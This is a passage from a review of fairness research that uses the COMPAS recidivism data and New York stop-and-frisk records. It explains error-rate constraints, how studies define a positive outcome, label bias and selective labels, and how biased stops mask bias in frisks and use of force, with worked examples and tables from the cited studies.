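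Bias in whom officers stop can also distort studies of what happens after a stop. If officers stop Black people for slight reasons and white people only for strong ones, a smaller share of the Black people stopped will warrant a frisk. Equal frisk rates would then mean that officers were frisking Black people on weaker grounds. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* shows that the usual methods can severely underestimate bias for this reason, or miss it entirely. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* finds that, if there was a plausible level of discrimination in stops, New York's records support the conclusion that officers discriminated in using force. That conclusion is fragile because it also depends on whom officers encountered on patrol.

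Most of these tests also take the placement of officers as given. Coviello and Persico found more stops per resident in precincts with a larger share of Black residents (a correlation of 0.39), but a comparison within precincts can't show whether the department sent officers there because of crime or because of race. They explain that finding out would require knowing how much crime each additional officer prevents in each precinct, which the stop records don't show. It is also unclear which allocation would be biased against a neighbourhood, since more officers may mean both less crime and more stops for its residents.

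## How have the datasets been used to test fair classifiers?

Researchers need real records to test methods for making classifiers fairer, and the Broward County file quickly became a standard choice. It appears 81 times in the survey by Fabris and colleagues, compared with 118 times for Adult and 35 for German Credit, a set of loan records. Only nine of the survey's 226 datasets appear in ten or more papers. New York's stop-and-frisk files are not among the nine, and the survey lists five fairness studies for them.

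Most of these experiments follow the same pattern. The researcher chooses which column to predict and which columns to predict it from, splits the rows at random, and trains an ordinary model on one part. They test the model on the other part, measuring its accuracy and how much its results differ between groups. They then retrain it under a rule that limits the difference, and repeat this with stricter limits. Each run gives one point on a graph of accuracy against disparity. A good method loses little accuracy as the disparity shrinks.

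### Equalising error rates in Broward County

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*. They used data on 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's filtered sample, which still included the recidivists screened too late. A logistic regression predicted a new arrest within two years from age band, sex, race, number of prior offences, and whether the charge was a felony. They trained it on half the defendants, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results over five random splits.

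Without a fairness constraint, the model classified 66.8% of defendants correctly. Its false positive rate was 35% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants, and its false negative rate was 31% for Black defendants and 61% for white defendants. The model did not use the COMPAS score as an input, but its errors follow much the same pattern as those of Northpointe's score.

Training software can't easily work with a limit on the false positive rate itself. The rate is a count, so a small change to the model usually leaves it as it was and then makes it jump. Zafar and colleagues replaced it with a smoother quantity based on *d*, a person's distance from the boundary between the two predictions. Their method looks for the most accurate model that satisfies:

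−c ≤ (1/N) × Σ (z − z̄) × g ≤ c

Here z is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, z̄ is its average, and the sum runs over all N people in the training data. The value of g is −d for a false positive and zero for everyone else. A smaller c makes the constraint stricter.

Suppose there are ten people, five in each group, so z̄ is 0.5. The model wrongly flags two people in group 0, who are 1.0 and 0.5 past the boundary, and one person in group 1, who is 0.5 past it. Group 0 contributes −0.5 × −1.5 = 0.75 to the sum and group 1 contributes 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25. The total is 0.5, and dividing by ten gives 0.05. If c is 0.02, the boundary has to move until the two groups' contributions nearly cancel.

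A matching constraint covers false negatives. The researchers compared their method with a cruder one, which retrains the model with growing penalties for errors in the worse-off group, and with a method by Hardt, Price and Srebro that gives each race its own threshold after training. With each method aiming to equalise both error rates, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | False positive rate, Black minus white | False negative rate, Black minus white |
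|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 66.8% | 18 points | −30 points |
| Zafar and colleagues' constraint | 66.1% | 3 points | −11 points |
| Growing penalties | 66.0% | 1 point | −9 points |
| Separate thresholds | 64.5% | −1 point | −1 point |

The constraint reduced the number of correct predictions by about 18 among the 2,639 people in each test set. Separate thresholds reduced it by about 61 but removed almost the whole gap. The cruder method narrowed both gaps slightly more than the new one, with nearly the same accuracy.

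The loss of accuracy was small partly because Black defendants had more false positives and fewer false negatives, so flagging fewer of them reduced both gaps. Zafar and colleagues also tried invented data in which one group had more errors of both kinds. On that data, equalising both rates lowered accuracy from 80% to 69%.

They attribute the gap that remained on COMPAS to the small training set, but the constraint's formula is probably part of the reason. It averages over everyone in a group, whereas a false positive rate counts only the people with no new arrest, who made up 48% of the Black defendants and 61% of the white ones. If false positives were equally far from the decision boundary in both groups, a model could meet the constraint exactly and still have a false positive rate 1.28 times as high for Black defendants. The synthetic datasets had equal base rates, so this problem could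 not arise in them.

### What counts as a positive

Zafar and colleagues treated a new arrest as the positive outcome. This follows medical usage, in which a positive result means that the test detected the condition. It also matches ProPublica's file, where the recidivism column contains a 1 for people who reoffended. In research on loans or hiring, by contrast, "positive" often means the decision an applicant wants. *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017), by the same group, uses that second meaning, so a positive is a person who did not reoffend or did not have a weapon.

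"Equality of opportunity" requires an equal true positive rate in each group, so its effect depends on which outcome counts as positive. If a positive is a new arrest, the criterion equalises the share of recidivists whom the model flags, and therefore the false negative rates. If a positive is the absence of a new arrest, it equalises the share of non-recidivists whom the model clears, and therefore what ProPublica called false positive rates. Two papers can thus apply equality of opportunity to the same dataset but equalise different error rates.

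Ratios are even easier to misread. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline from US employment law, a group selected less than 80% as often as the most favoured group may be suffering discrimination. COMPAS left 41% of Black and 65% of white defendants unflagged, a ratio of 0.63, which fails the rule. The shares flagged were 59% and 35%, a ratio of 1.69, which appears to pass only because it treats being flagged as a good outcome for the defendant.

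### Weapon stops with the classes balanced

*From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* also tested its method on New York's stops. It borrows an idea from economics, that a division is fair if nobody would rather have someone else's share. A pair of decision rules, one for each race, passes if each group does at least as well under its own rule as it would under the other group's:

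benefit to A under A's rule ≥ benefit to A under B's rule

and the same for B. The benefit here is the share of a group that the model clears. Suppose the rule for Black pedestrians clears 80% of them, and the rule for white pedestrians would clear only 75% of them. Black pedestrians as a group then have no reason to want the other rule, even if it clears 85% of white pedestrians. The paper reports that this weaker demand allows more accurate decisions than requiring equal outcomes does. It depends on having separate rules for each race, however, which would face the same legal objection as race-specific thresholds.

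The experiment began with 84,869 stops for suspected weapon possession from 2012 and kept 5,832 of them, half with a weapon and half without. Researchers often balance data this way when one outcome is rare. Only about 3% of the original stops found a weapon, so a model that always predicted no weapon would have been 97% accurate without identifying a single one.

Balancing the data leaves error rates roughly intact, because it removes unarmed people at random, but it greatly changes predictive values. Suppose a model classifies 74% of both armed and unarmed people correctly. In the balanced data, 74% of the people it flags have a weapon, but in the original stops only about 9% would. Findings about predictive parity or calibration in the balanced data would therefore not apply to the people police actually stopped.

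Ali, Zafar and colleagues (2019), in *Loss-Aversively Fair Classification*, give detailed results for a balanced table of the same size, with 19 features. They left out the precinct and the time of the stop because those columns were too sparse, although location explains much of the racial gap in how often weapon stops succeed. They first equalised the share of unarmed people whom the model cleared. They then added a condition that neither group's share could fall below its level under the original model, on the theory that people resent losses more than they value gains. Restated as wrongful flags, the results were:

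| Model | Accuracy | Unarmed white people flagged | Unarmed Black people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 74.4% | 31% | 18% |
| Equal rates | 71.4% | 28% | 24% |
| Equal rates, neither group worse off | 71% | 19% | 16% |

The original model's errors fell more heavily on white people, the reverse of the pattern in Broward County. This is likely because officers stopped white people on stronger evidence. Based on the hit rates for weapon stops in 2011 and 2012, roughly three-quarters of the white people in a balanced dataset would have had a weapon, compared with two-fifths of the Black people. A model trained on such data learns to rate white pedestrians as more likely to be armed. The ordinary fairness constraint then narrows the gap mostly by raising the share of unarmed Black people who are flagged from 18% to 24%, even though a court had found that the police practice discriminated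 against Black people.

The added condition avoids this result, but the model misses more weapons. Half the people in the table were armed, so an accuracy of 71% implies that the model detected only about 60% of them. The unconstrained model detected somewhere between 67% and 80%.

### The same records, different tasks

Chen, Shahverdi and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency Tools for Fairness in AI (Luskin)*, used the same year of stops but kept 477,840 of the 532,911 rows, about eighty times as many as the balanced table. They included stops for every type of suspected crime and used 33 of the 112 columns. Their model predicts whether the officer frisked the person, so it learns to imitate police decisions rather than to find weapons.

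Chen and colleagues prioritized fairness over accuracy because they knew those decisions might be biased. Their criterion, "controlled fairness", compares people in similar situations. Among assault suspects, for example, the model should predict a frisk for equal shares of white and nonwhite people.

They proposed two ways to equalize the share of each group predicted to be frisked, both of which change the training labels. One lowers the model's risk estimates for the group with the higher share until the shares match, then trains a second model on the adjusted predictions. The other starts from the officers' decisions and changes as few labels as possible from "frisked" to "not frisked", beginning with the people whom the first model rates least likely to be frisked. Both methods produce a model that imitates the officers more even-handedly but could still recommend frisking people who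 are very unlikely to have a weapon.

Other researchers made different choices again:

| Work | Records used | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | 5,832 weapon stops, balanced | No weapon |
| Chen and colleagues | 477,840 stops of all kinds | A frisk |
| *WILDS* | 621,696 weapon stops | A weapon |
| *Bias In, Bias Out* | Over 350,000 searches | Contraband of any kind |

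The inputs vary too. *Bias In, Bias Out* leaves the officer's stated reasons for the stop out of its model. This imitates a common situation where the decision-maker knows things that the data scientist does not.

Studies of the Florida data also differ in what their models predict. Zafar et al. and Chen et al. predicted rearrest, while Cofone and Khern-am-nuai predicted whether COMPAS had rated a defendant high or low. The accuracy of a model trained on COMPAS ratings measures how often it matches those ratings, including the ones that were wrong.

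Research on fair ranking often relies on a similar assumption. The algorithm in Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues' *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) takes a list sorted by an existing score and looks for the closest list that satisfies a fairness condition. It repeatedly swaps neighbours in the list, which lets it use a protected attribute such as age without dividing people into bands. Each swap counts as a loss, and in one version the loss is larger when the two scores are further apart. If someone applied the algorithm to COMPAS scores, the total loss would measure how far the new ranking was from Northpointe's, but not whether it predicted rearrest any worse.

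### Why WILDS left the stops out of its main benchmark

*WILDS* collects datasets on which models perform worse because the data they are used on differ from the data they were trained on. It examined whether New York's weapon stops had this problem across races and boroughs. It set a single citywide threshold so that the flagged stops contained 60% of the weapons in the test data, then calculated the precision, or positive predictive value, for each race and borough. Other thresholds gave similar results.

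This measure suits the data better than accuracy does, since weapons are so rare. It also corresponds to a practical question: how many unarmed people in each group would police have to stop to find a given number of weapons?

The stop-and-frisk data are in an appendix, among datasets whose shifts "do not cause performance drops". A model trained on them can still work less well for some groups. When officers stopped people on suspicion of carrying a weapon, they found one far less often on Black people than on white people, so precision is likely to be lower for Black people whichever group supplied the training data. The main benchmark is meant for gaps that better training could close. This gap probably arises because officers stopped many Black people on weak evidence, which a new training method can't change.

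### An accuracy ceiling near two-thirds

Methods tested on the Florida data tend to reach similar accuracy, and a much-debated 2018 study helps explain why. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS's predictions with those of people recruited online who had no particular knowledge of criminal justice. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants, including their age, sex, charge and criminal record, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Participants were told after each answer whether they were right.

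| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65% |
| One participant, on average | 62% |
| Majority vote of 20 participants | 67% |
| Logistic regression on age and number of prior convictions | 67% |

The American Judges Association's *Should Judges Be More Cautious About Risk Assessment Instruments?* (2018) reprints Dressel and Farid's conclusion that lay people were "as accurate and fair as COMPAS at predicting recidivism". The participants' predictions showed about the same racial disparity as COMPAS's. Although they did not know the defendants' race, their pooled votes wrongly flagged 37% of Black and 27% of white defendants who did not reoffend.

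The company equivant replied that the study had misdescribed COMPAS as using 137 inputs and had not validated its results on an independent sample. The second objection is partly valid. Dressel and Farid tested their regression on defendants it had not been trained on, but they came from the same county and years as the training data. COMPAS was not fitted to Broward County's records, so the comparison slightly favours the simple model. A fair test of whether two facts can replace COMPAS would involve training the regression in one place and testing it in another.

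Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, objected to the comparison between COMPAS and human participants. Two of them, Lowenkamp and Flores, had also written the 2016 reply to ProPublica. They pointed out that COMPAS was more accurate than the typical individual and only matched a group of twenty. They also argued that the study had "loaded the deck" by giving participants a short list of relevant facts and constant feedback. A judge has to pick those facts out of a whole case file and rarely learns how a prediction turned out. This is a good reason not to conclude that judges would do as well as COMPAS, but it doesn't affect the two-feature regression result.

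Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed the same data and compared probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Accuracy treats a 51% estimate and a 95% estimate as the same prediction, but a court deciding whom to release may want to know the probability. Statistical methods did better than the participants in important respects when their probabilities were compared.

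Dressel and Farid also tried a regression with seven features and a more flexible model, and neither beat their two-feature model. This is the most important finding for testing classifiers, and none of the replies undermines it. The columns in ProPublica's file seem to contain little information about rearrest beyond a defendant's age and record, so a better algorithm can improve predictions very little. Zafar and colleagues reached 66.8% accuracy in 2016. Ten years later, the best of three standard models in a new study reached 68.6% on a slightly different sample. By comparison, predicting that nobody will be rearrested is right about 55% of the time.

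The fair methods in Zafar and colleagues' comparison differ in accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, while accuracy measured on 2,639 people has a margin of error of about 1.8 points. Chance can therefore easily determine which method looks best. Testing every method on the same people, as they did, makes the comparison more reliable than those figures suggest, but a difference of half a point is still weak evidence that one method is better.

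### Splits, settings and encodings

Fairness measurements are even less stable because they depend on smaller groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports that Sorelle Friedler and colleagues compared several fairness methods on several datasets in 2019 and found that the results changed with the random split between training and test data, so a method that did better than others on one split could do worse on another.

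They also found that data preparation affected the results, including how a study encodes its columns. In the COMPAS data, race can be coded as six categories, two, or "Caucasian" and everyone else, and age can be a number or a range. Each version gives the model different information, and changing the racial categories also changes which disparity the study measures.

In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) traced much of the variability to many earlier studies not having tuned their models' settings, such as how strongly to penalise complexity. Results often became steadier once these settings were tuned. The way a study handled missing or faulty entries also affected how well a fairness method worked. Careful practice can fix these problems, but rankings of methods from papers that skipped the tuning may be unreliable.

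*Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms* (2020) criticises an earlier comparison for judging each method at a single setting. Most methods have a control, like Zafar and colleagues' c, that trades accuracy for equality. A method run at a loose setting may look more accurate than one run at a strict setting only because it enforces less equality. Plotting results across the whole range of settings avoids this problem.

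### Post-processing across eight evaluations

Narla's study, published in September 2026, tests post-processing on COMPAS and seven other evaluations, covering income, law school, lending, health and education. Post-processing changes a finished model's decisions without retraining it. Narla used a tool from the Fairlearn software library that picks a separate threshold for each group, much as Hardt, Price and Srebro had proposed. Some of the tool's decisions involve a random draw, so identical runs gave different answers until Narla fixed the random seed for that step too.

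The main measure is the largest difference between any two groups in the share of people the model flags. Where this gap started above 0.2, the method reduced it in 9 of 14 cases, counting each model on each dataset separately. Where it started below 0.05, the method made it worse in 3 of 4. In farm lending, for example, one model's gap grew from 0.009 to 0.031. (Two of the eight evaluations turned out to use the same law school data, so there are really seven sources.)

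A smaller gap did not always benefit the people concerned. One model for consumer loans predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Post-processing made the rates nearly equal, but only because the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every group, when the true rate was 20%.

COMPAS at first looks like a failure for the method, since the gap grew for two of the three models:

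| Model | Gap across all six racial groups | Gap across groups of at least 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.385 → 0.187 |
| Random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.202 → 0.163 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.857 → 0.571 | 0.361 → 0.200 |

The test data contained 1,235 defendants, of whom seven were Asian and one was Native American. Narla found that one of these two groups had the highest or lowest value in every COMPAS result. The gaps of 0.714, 0.857 and 0.571 are 5/7, 6/7 and 4/7. If a model flags the one Native American defendant and two of the seven Asian defendants, the gap is at least 5/7, regardless of its predictions for the other 1,227 people. Gradient boosting's apparent success may be due to changed predictions for two defendants.

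Without those eight people, the method narrows the gap for all three models. Applying the same check to census data and choosing thresholds on records not used to train the model reverses all five failures among the cases with large initial gaps. But none of the COMPAS models gets its gap below 0.1, the level researchers often treat as acceptable.

After post-processing, accuracy on COMPAS fell by at most 3.5 points, and gradient boosting's rose slightly. But post-processing both imposed a fairness constraint and changed how thresholds were chosen. The original models flagged anyone with an estimated risk above one half, while post-processing chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives recidivists and non-recidivists equal weight. Narla did not run the unconstrained models with thresholds chosen this way, so the effect of the fairness constraint alone is unknown.

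## Can arrests and searches stand in for offending?

Most experiments on these datasets judge a model against the arrests or weapons that police recorded. These records can be biased or incomplete. Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome misstates the real one more in one group than in another. If a defendant commits a burglary and nobody catches him, the Florida file counts him as someone who did not reoffend. The selective labels problem is that some outcomes are missing because an earlier decision kept anyone from observing them. A defendant in jail has little chance of a new arrest, and officers may miss a weapon on a pedestrian they don't search.

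A researcher can often tell which outcomes are missing and try to estimate them from similar people, but cannot tell from the file which recorded outcomes are wrong.

### Equal offending, unequal arrests

Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, and 500 in each group reoffend. In both groups, a tool flags 70% of those who reoffend and 30% of those who don't. Police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in group A but only 50% in group B, and they arrest nobody who didn't reoffend.

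| | A, flagged | A, not flagged | B, flagged | B, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, arrested | 280 | 120 | 175 | 75 |
| Reoffended, not arrested | 70 | 30 | 175 | 75 |
| Did not reoffend | 150 | 350 | 150 | 350 |

An auditor who sees only arrests puts the second and third rows together and gets these results:

| | True value in both groups | Measured in A | Measured in B |
|---|---|---|---|
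| Base rate | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 37% | 43% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 56% | 35% |

The tool now seems to be harsher on group B, whose offenders are more likely to escape arrest. If the auditor raised the threshold for group B in response, the tool would become unfair to group A, which police watch more closely. Only the false negative rate is accurate, because police caught flagged and unflagged offenders equally often.

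Calibration can mislead in the opposite way. Suppose a score predicts arrest accurately, so that in both groups, 40% of the people who score 40% are arrested again. Since police catch 80% of offenders in group A and 50% in group B, half of the people with that score in group A reoffended, compared with 80% in group B. A judge who treats everyone with that score alike holds group A to a stricter standard, but the tool looks perfectly calibrated when checked against arrest records. COMPAS could have this problem, because the tests that Northpointe and the criminologists ran all used arrests.

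### How many hidden reoffenders would change the COMPAS findings?

Nobody knows how many Broward defendants reoffended without being arrested, but researchers can calculate how many it would take to overturn a finding. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova call these people hidden recidivists. For simplicity, they assume that police arrested nobody wrongly and that all hidden recidivists are white. The second assumption is less extreme than it sounds, because the number of hidden recidivists can represent the extra hidden recidivism among white defendants compared with Black defendants.

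Suppose *h* white defendants were hidden recidivists and COMPAS had flagged *j* of them. Using ProPublica's counts, the true rates for white defendants would be:

false positive rate = (349 − *j*)/(1,488 − *h*)

false negative rate = (461 + *h* − *j*)/(966 + *h*)

positive predictive value = (505 + *j*)/854

If 12% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, about 294 people, the two groups would have reoffended at the same rate. The table shows the lowest and highest values that the formulas then allow, along with the values if COMPAS had flagged hidden recidivists as often as it flagged the recorded ones:

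| | White, measured | White, possible range | White, flagged at the same rate | Black, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 5% to 29% | 16% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 37% to 60% | 48% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 59% to 94% | 77% | 63% |

The gaps in error rates remain throughout the range. They would remain even if the groups offended at the same rate, because COMPAS flagged a much larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants. With equal offending, the same error rates for both groups would have produced equal shares flagged. This contradicts a common reading of the impossibility theorems, that the gaps are a side effect of different rearrest rates and would disappear if the groups offended equally.

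No amount of hidden recidivism among white defendants could narrow both gaps. The false positive gap shrinks only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23% of the hidden recidivists, and the false negative gap shrinks only if it flagged more than 52% of them.

Northpointe's argument is more vulnerable to hidden recidivism. In the case where COMPAS flagged hidden and recorded recidivists at the same rate, 77% of flagged white defendants reoffended, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants, so predictive parity fails. Fogliato and colleagues also repeated the kind of regression test that had shown COMPAS to be well calibrated by race. If 4% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, COMPAS might fail the test, depending on the scores of those defendants. At 7%, or about 170 people, it would fail whatever their scores were.

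A second test, which compares the groups separately at each score, was even more fragile. Twenty hidden recidivists, less than 1% of the white defendants in the file, were enough to make COMPAS fail it if all of them had a score of 8. If no more than a tenth of the true recidivists at any score could be hidden, it took 30, spread over scores 6 to 8. These are worst cases, chosen to make COMPAS fail with the fewest hidden recidivists, and a tool can fail a significance test without being badly miscalibrated.

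Accuracy is uncertain too. With 12% hidden recidivists, the true AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51, close to guessing, to 0.84.

Reoffending that doesn't lead to an arrest can also make a fair tool look biased. Fogliato and colleagues trained a model on Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk. That apparent bias could disappear if 1,001 of 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without being arrested. If the state had adjusted such a model to match arrests, it would have lowered white offenders' scores, perhaps without justification.

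*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) computes limits like these automatically, without a separate derivation for each measure. Its results for COMPAS exactly match those from the earlier formulas, and it extends the approach to other kinds of bias and benchmark datasets. It also cautions that a sensitivity analysis built on unrealistic assumptions can be "dangerously misleading".

### Which offenders do police arrest?

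All of this assumes that white offenders are more likely than Black offenders to escape arrest. There is good reason to think this is true for drug crimes, though the evidence on violent crime looks different. Surveys suggest that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, but Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each had one offender and one victim, and police had recorded both as Black or white. The share of incidents that led to an arrest was higher for white offenders in every category:

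| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Much of the difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Each area arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but combining the areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points. Possible explanations are that police put less effort into crimes with Black victims and that residents who distrust the police are less willing to help them.

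Fogliato and colleagues then used a regression to account for the circumstances of each crime, such as injuries, weapons and whether the victim knew the offender. White offenders' odds of arrest for robbery were still about 27% higher, but the differences for assault were tiny and those for murder and rape were not statistically significant. The estimates also changed with the mix of cases. For simple assaults and rapes with Black victims, for instance, white offenders seemed less likely to be arrested. They conclude that no single number describes the effect of race on arrest.

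These records cover only crimes that police knew about, in 16 states that don't include Florida or New York. Victims reported about two in five violent crimes to police in 2019. Even so, the records give little support to the idea that arrests generally exaggerate violent offending by Black people. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, who argue that fairness constraints may correct for biased arrests, write that reliable figures exist only for who gets arrested, not for who commits crimes. They overlook a national survey in which victims describe their attackers' race, and those descriptions roughly match arrests for violent crime.

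Label bias is therefore a stronger objection to ProPublica's general recidivism label, which includes drug and other minor offences, than to its violent recidivism label. But arrests for violence are still a poor measure of violent offending in other respects. A tool trained on both Tennessee cities would tend to underestimate the risk of people in Memphis, and any tool trained on arrests will tend to underestimate the risk of sex offenders, because so few rapes lead to an arrest. The number of prior arrests, one of the best predictors in the Florida file, has the same defects as the label.

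### Fair among the people police stopped, unfair in the city

In New York, the larger difficulty is selective labels. A developer building a model to choose whom to search has weapon records only for people officers had already stopped. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, by Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou, examines what happens when the developer equalises error rates among those people and then applies the model to everyone.

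Suppose a city has 100 unarmed Black residents and 100 unarmed white residents, and in each group the model would rate 80 as low-risk, 16 as medium-risk and 4 as high-risk. Officers stop all 100 of the Black residents but only the 20 white residents who would be rated medium- or high-risk. The developer wants the model to flag 20% of the unarmed people in each group's stop records. That means flagging the 20 Black people at medium risk or above, but only the 4 white people at high risk, who make up 20% of the white people stopped. This rule passes the fairness test on the stop records, but across the city it flags 20% of unarmed Black residents and 4% of unarmed white residents.

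Kallus and Zhou call the remaining gap residual unfairness. Officers needed more suspicion to stop a white person, so the unarmed white people in the records look riskier than unarmed white people in general. Kallus and Zhou prove that this gap doesn't arise if the chance of a stop depends only on race. If officers stopped a random half of one group and a random tenth of the other, each group's records would still be representative, and error rates that were equal in the records would also be equal in the city.

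To measure the gap in New York, they trained a logistic regression on weapon stops and set a separate threshold for each race. They then weighted the stops to resemble the city's population. Within each racial group, the weight is in effect:

weight of a stop = share of the group's residents who live in that precinct ÷ share of the group's stops made in that precinct

If 2% of white residents lived in a precinct that accounted for 1% of stops of white people, each of those stops would count twice. The next table shows the share of unarmed people the model would target. The first rule equalises only this share, and the second also equalises the share of armed people the model misses.

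| Group | First rule, people stopped | First rule, city | Second rule, people stopped | Second rule, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |

In the stop records, the second rule also misses 20% of armed people in every group. Across the city, it misses an estimated 22% of armed white people, 15% of armed Black people and 12% of armed white Hispanic people, so both kinds of error favour white residents.

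The city figures are less reliable than the proof. No records show how residents ordinarily behave, so Kallus and Zhou assumed that residents would show suspicious behaviour as often as stopped people of the same race and precinct, though they presumably show it much less often. Because the weights within each group vary only by precinct, the experiment captures the effect of where police made stops, but not of whom they stopped on a particular street.

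### How biased searches can favour the people searched

*Bias In, Bias Out*, by the economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth, seems to reach the opposite conclusion from the same kind of records. In their model, an officer estimates the chance that a person has contraband, partly from information that is not recorded in the data. The officer searches a white person if that chance is at least *c* and a Black person if it is at least *c* − *τ*, where *τ* measures the officer's bias.

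Suppose half of each racial group is acting nervously, and nervous people have a 20% chance of having contraband, compared with 2% for calm people. A biased officer searches everyone in the Black group but only nervous people in the white group. The officer finds contraband on 11% of the Black people searched and 20% of the white people searched. A model trained on the search records, which don't include nervousness, will therefore rate white people as nearly twice as risky, although the true figure is 11% in both groups.

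Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They prove that as officers become more biased, the model's risk estimates for Black people fall or stay the same, while those for white people don't change. The result compares models trained on more and less biased searches, but doesn't show that any of them is fair.

They illustrated this with New York's search records. They trained a model on some of the searches, using the officers' stated reasons for each stop and facts such as age, build, time and place. They then used the model to simulate officers with different amounts of bias, and discarded the searches in the remaining data that those officers would not have made. Each simulation kept half of the searches, but the share of those involving Black people ranged from 80% to 95%. Finally, they trained new models on the searches that were left, but without the stated reasons. The more biased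 the simulated officers were, the fewer Black people the new models placed in the riskier half.

Changing what the models predicted reversed the outcome. Models trained to predict whether an officer would search someone rated Black people as riskier when the officers were more biased. So did models that treated everyone the officers hadn't searched as having no contraband. The first kind resembles Chen and colleagues' model of frisks. A developer can thus make a model inherit or reverse officers' bias by choosing a different label.

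The two papers don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions and ask different questions:

| | Kallus and Zhou | Rambachan and Roth |
|---|---|---|
| What officers know | Nothing relevant beyond the recorded facts | Relevant facts that the records omit |
| Officers' stated reasons | Available to the model | Hidden from the model |
| Fairness adjustment | Separate thresholds that equalise error rates | None |
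| Comparison | Error rates of different groups in the city | Models trained on more and less biased searches |

When officers search a group too readily, the records fill with low-risk members of that group. If the model has all the relevant information, its risk estimates are still right, but a developer who equalises error rates across groups will set too low a threshold for that group. If the model lacks some of what the officers saw, its estimates for the group will be too low relative to other groups, which helps the group when one threshold applies to everyone.

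Officers notice things that no form records, so the assumption in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* can't be strictly true. But the reversal can also disappear if the model doesn't use race, and its proof assumes that officers accurately report what they find. An officer who plants evidence on Black people, or overlooks it on white people, adds label bias to the problem of selective labels.

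### Force used after a biased stop

Biased stops can hide bias in the use of force, just as they can hide it in frisks. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, by Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo, divides encounters by whether the officer would have stopped the person whatever their race. Suppose officers see equal numbers of Black and white people in each kind of situation, and these are the stops that follow:

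| Situation | White people stopped | Force used | Black people stopped | Force used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, so officers stop everyone | 100 | 20 | 100 | 30 |
| Minor, so officers stop only Black people | 0 | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| All stops | 100 | 20 (20%) | 200 | 35 (17.5%) |

Officers used force against Black people 35 times, but would have used it 20 times if those people had been white. A researcher who compares the totals will still conclude that officers are slightly gentler with Black people, because the minor stops add many encounters in which force is rare.

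Knox, Lowe and Mummolo applied this reasoning to a 2019 study by the economist Roland Fryer that used New York's stop records. They estimated that about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people were handcuffed because of their race between 2003 and 2013 if bias in stops is ignored, and about 56,000 if it is corrected for. The same correction raises the estimated share of all force against Black and Hispanic people that was discriminatory from 10% to 39%.

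The correction assumes that officers record every stop in which they use force, that they never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a Black or Hispanic person pass, and that force is at least as likely in serious situations as in minor ones. These assumptions seem reasonable as approximations, although officers are known to leave some stops unrecorded.

A more consequential input is the share of stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white. The article puts this at 32% for Black people and 35% for Hispanic people, based on earlier studies of the same records. A researcher who accepted Coviello and Persico's finding of no bias in stops would set the share near zero, and most of the correction would vanish. (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo later published a *Corrigendum* about the values used in the main table and an *Erratum* about the wording of one result.)

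In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) objected to the wider claim that records shaped by discrimination can't reveal discrimination at a later stage. Their main example is a prosecutor who decides whether to charge people after police have arrested them. The arrests may be biased, but they happen before the prosecutor learns anyone's race. A researcher who has every fact the prosecutor saw can compare Black and white defendants with the same facts and attribute any difference in charging to the prosecutor.

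This requires a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded facts, a person's actual race must be unrelated to what the prosecutor would decide if told the person was Black, and to what the prosecutor would decide if told the person was white. The condition fails if, for example, the prosecutor reads witness statements that the researcher doesn't have, and those statements are more common in white defendants' cases.

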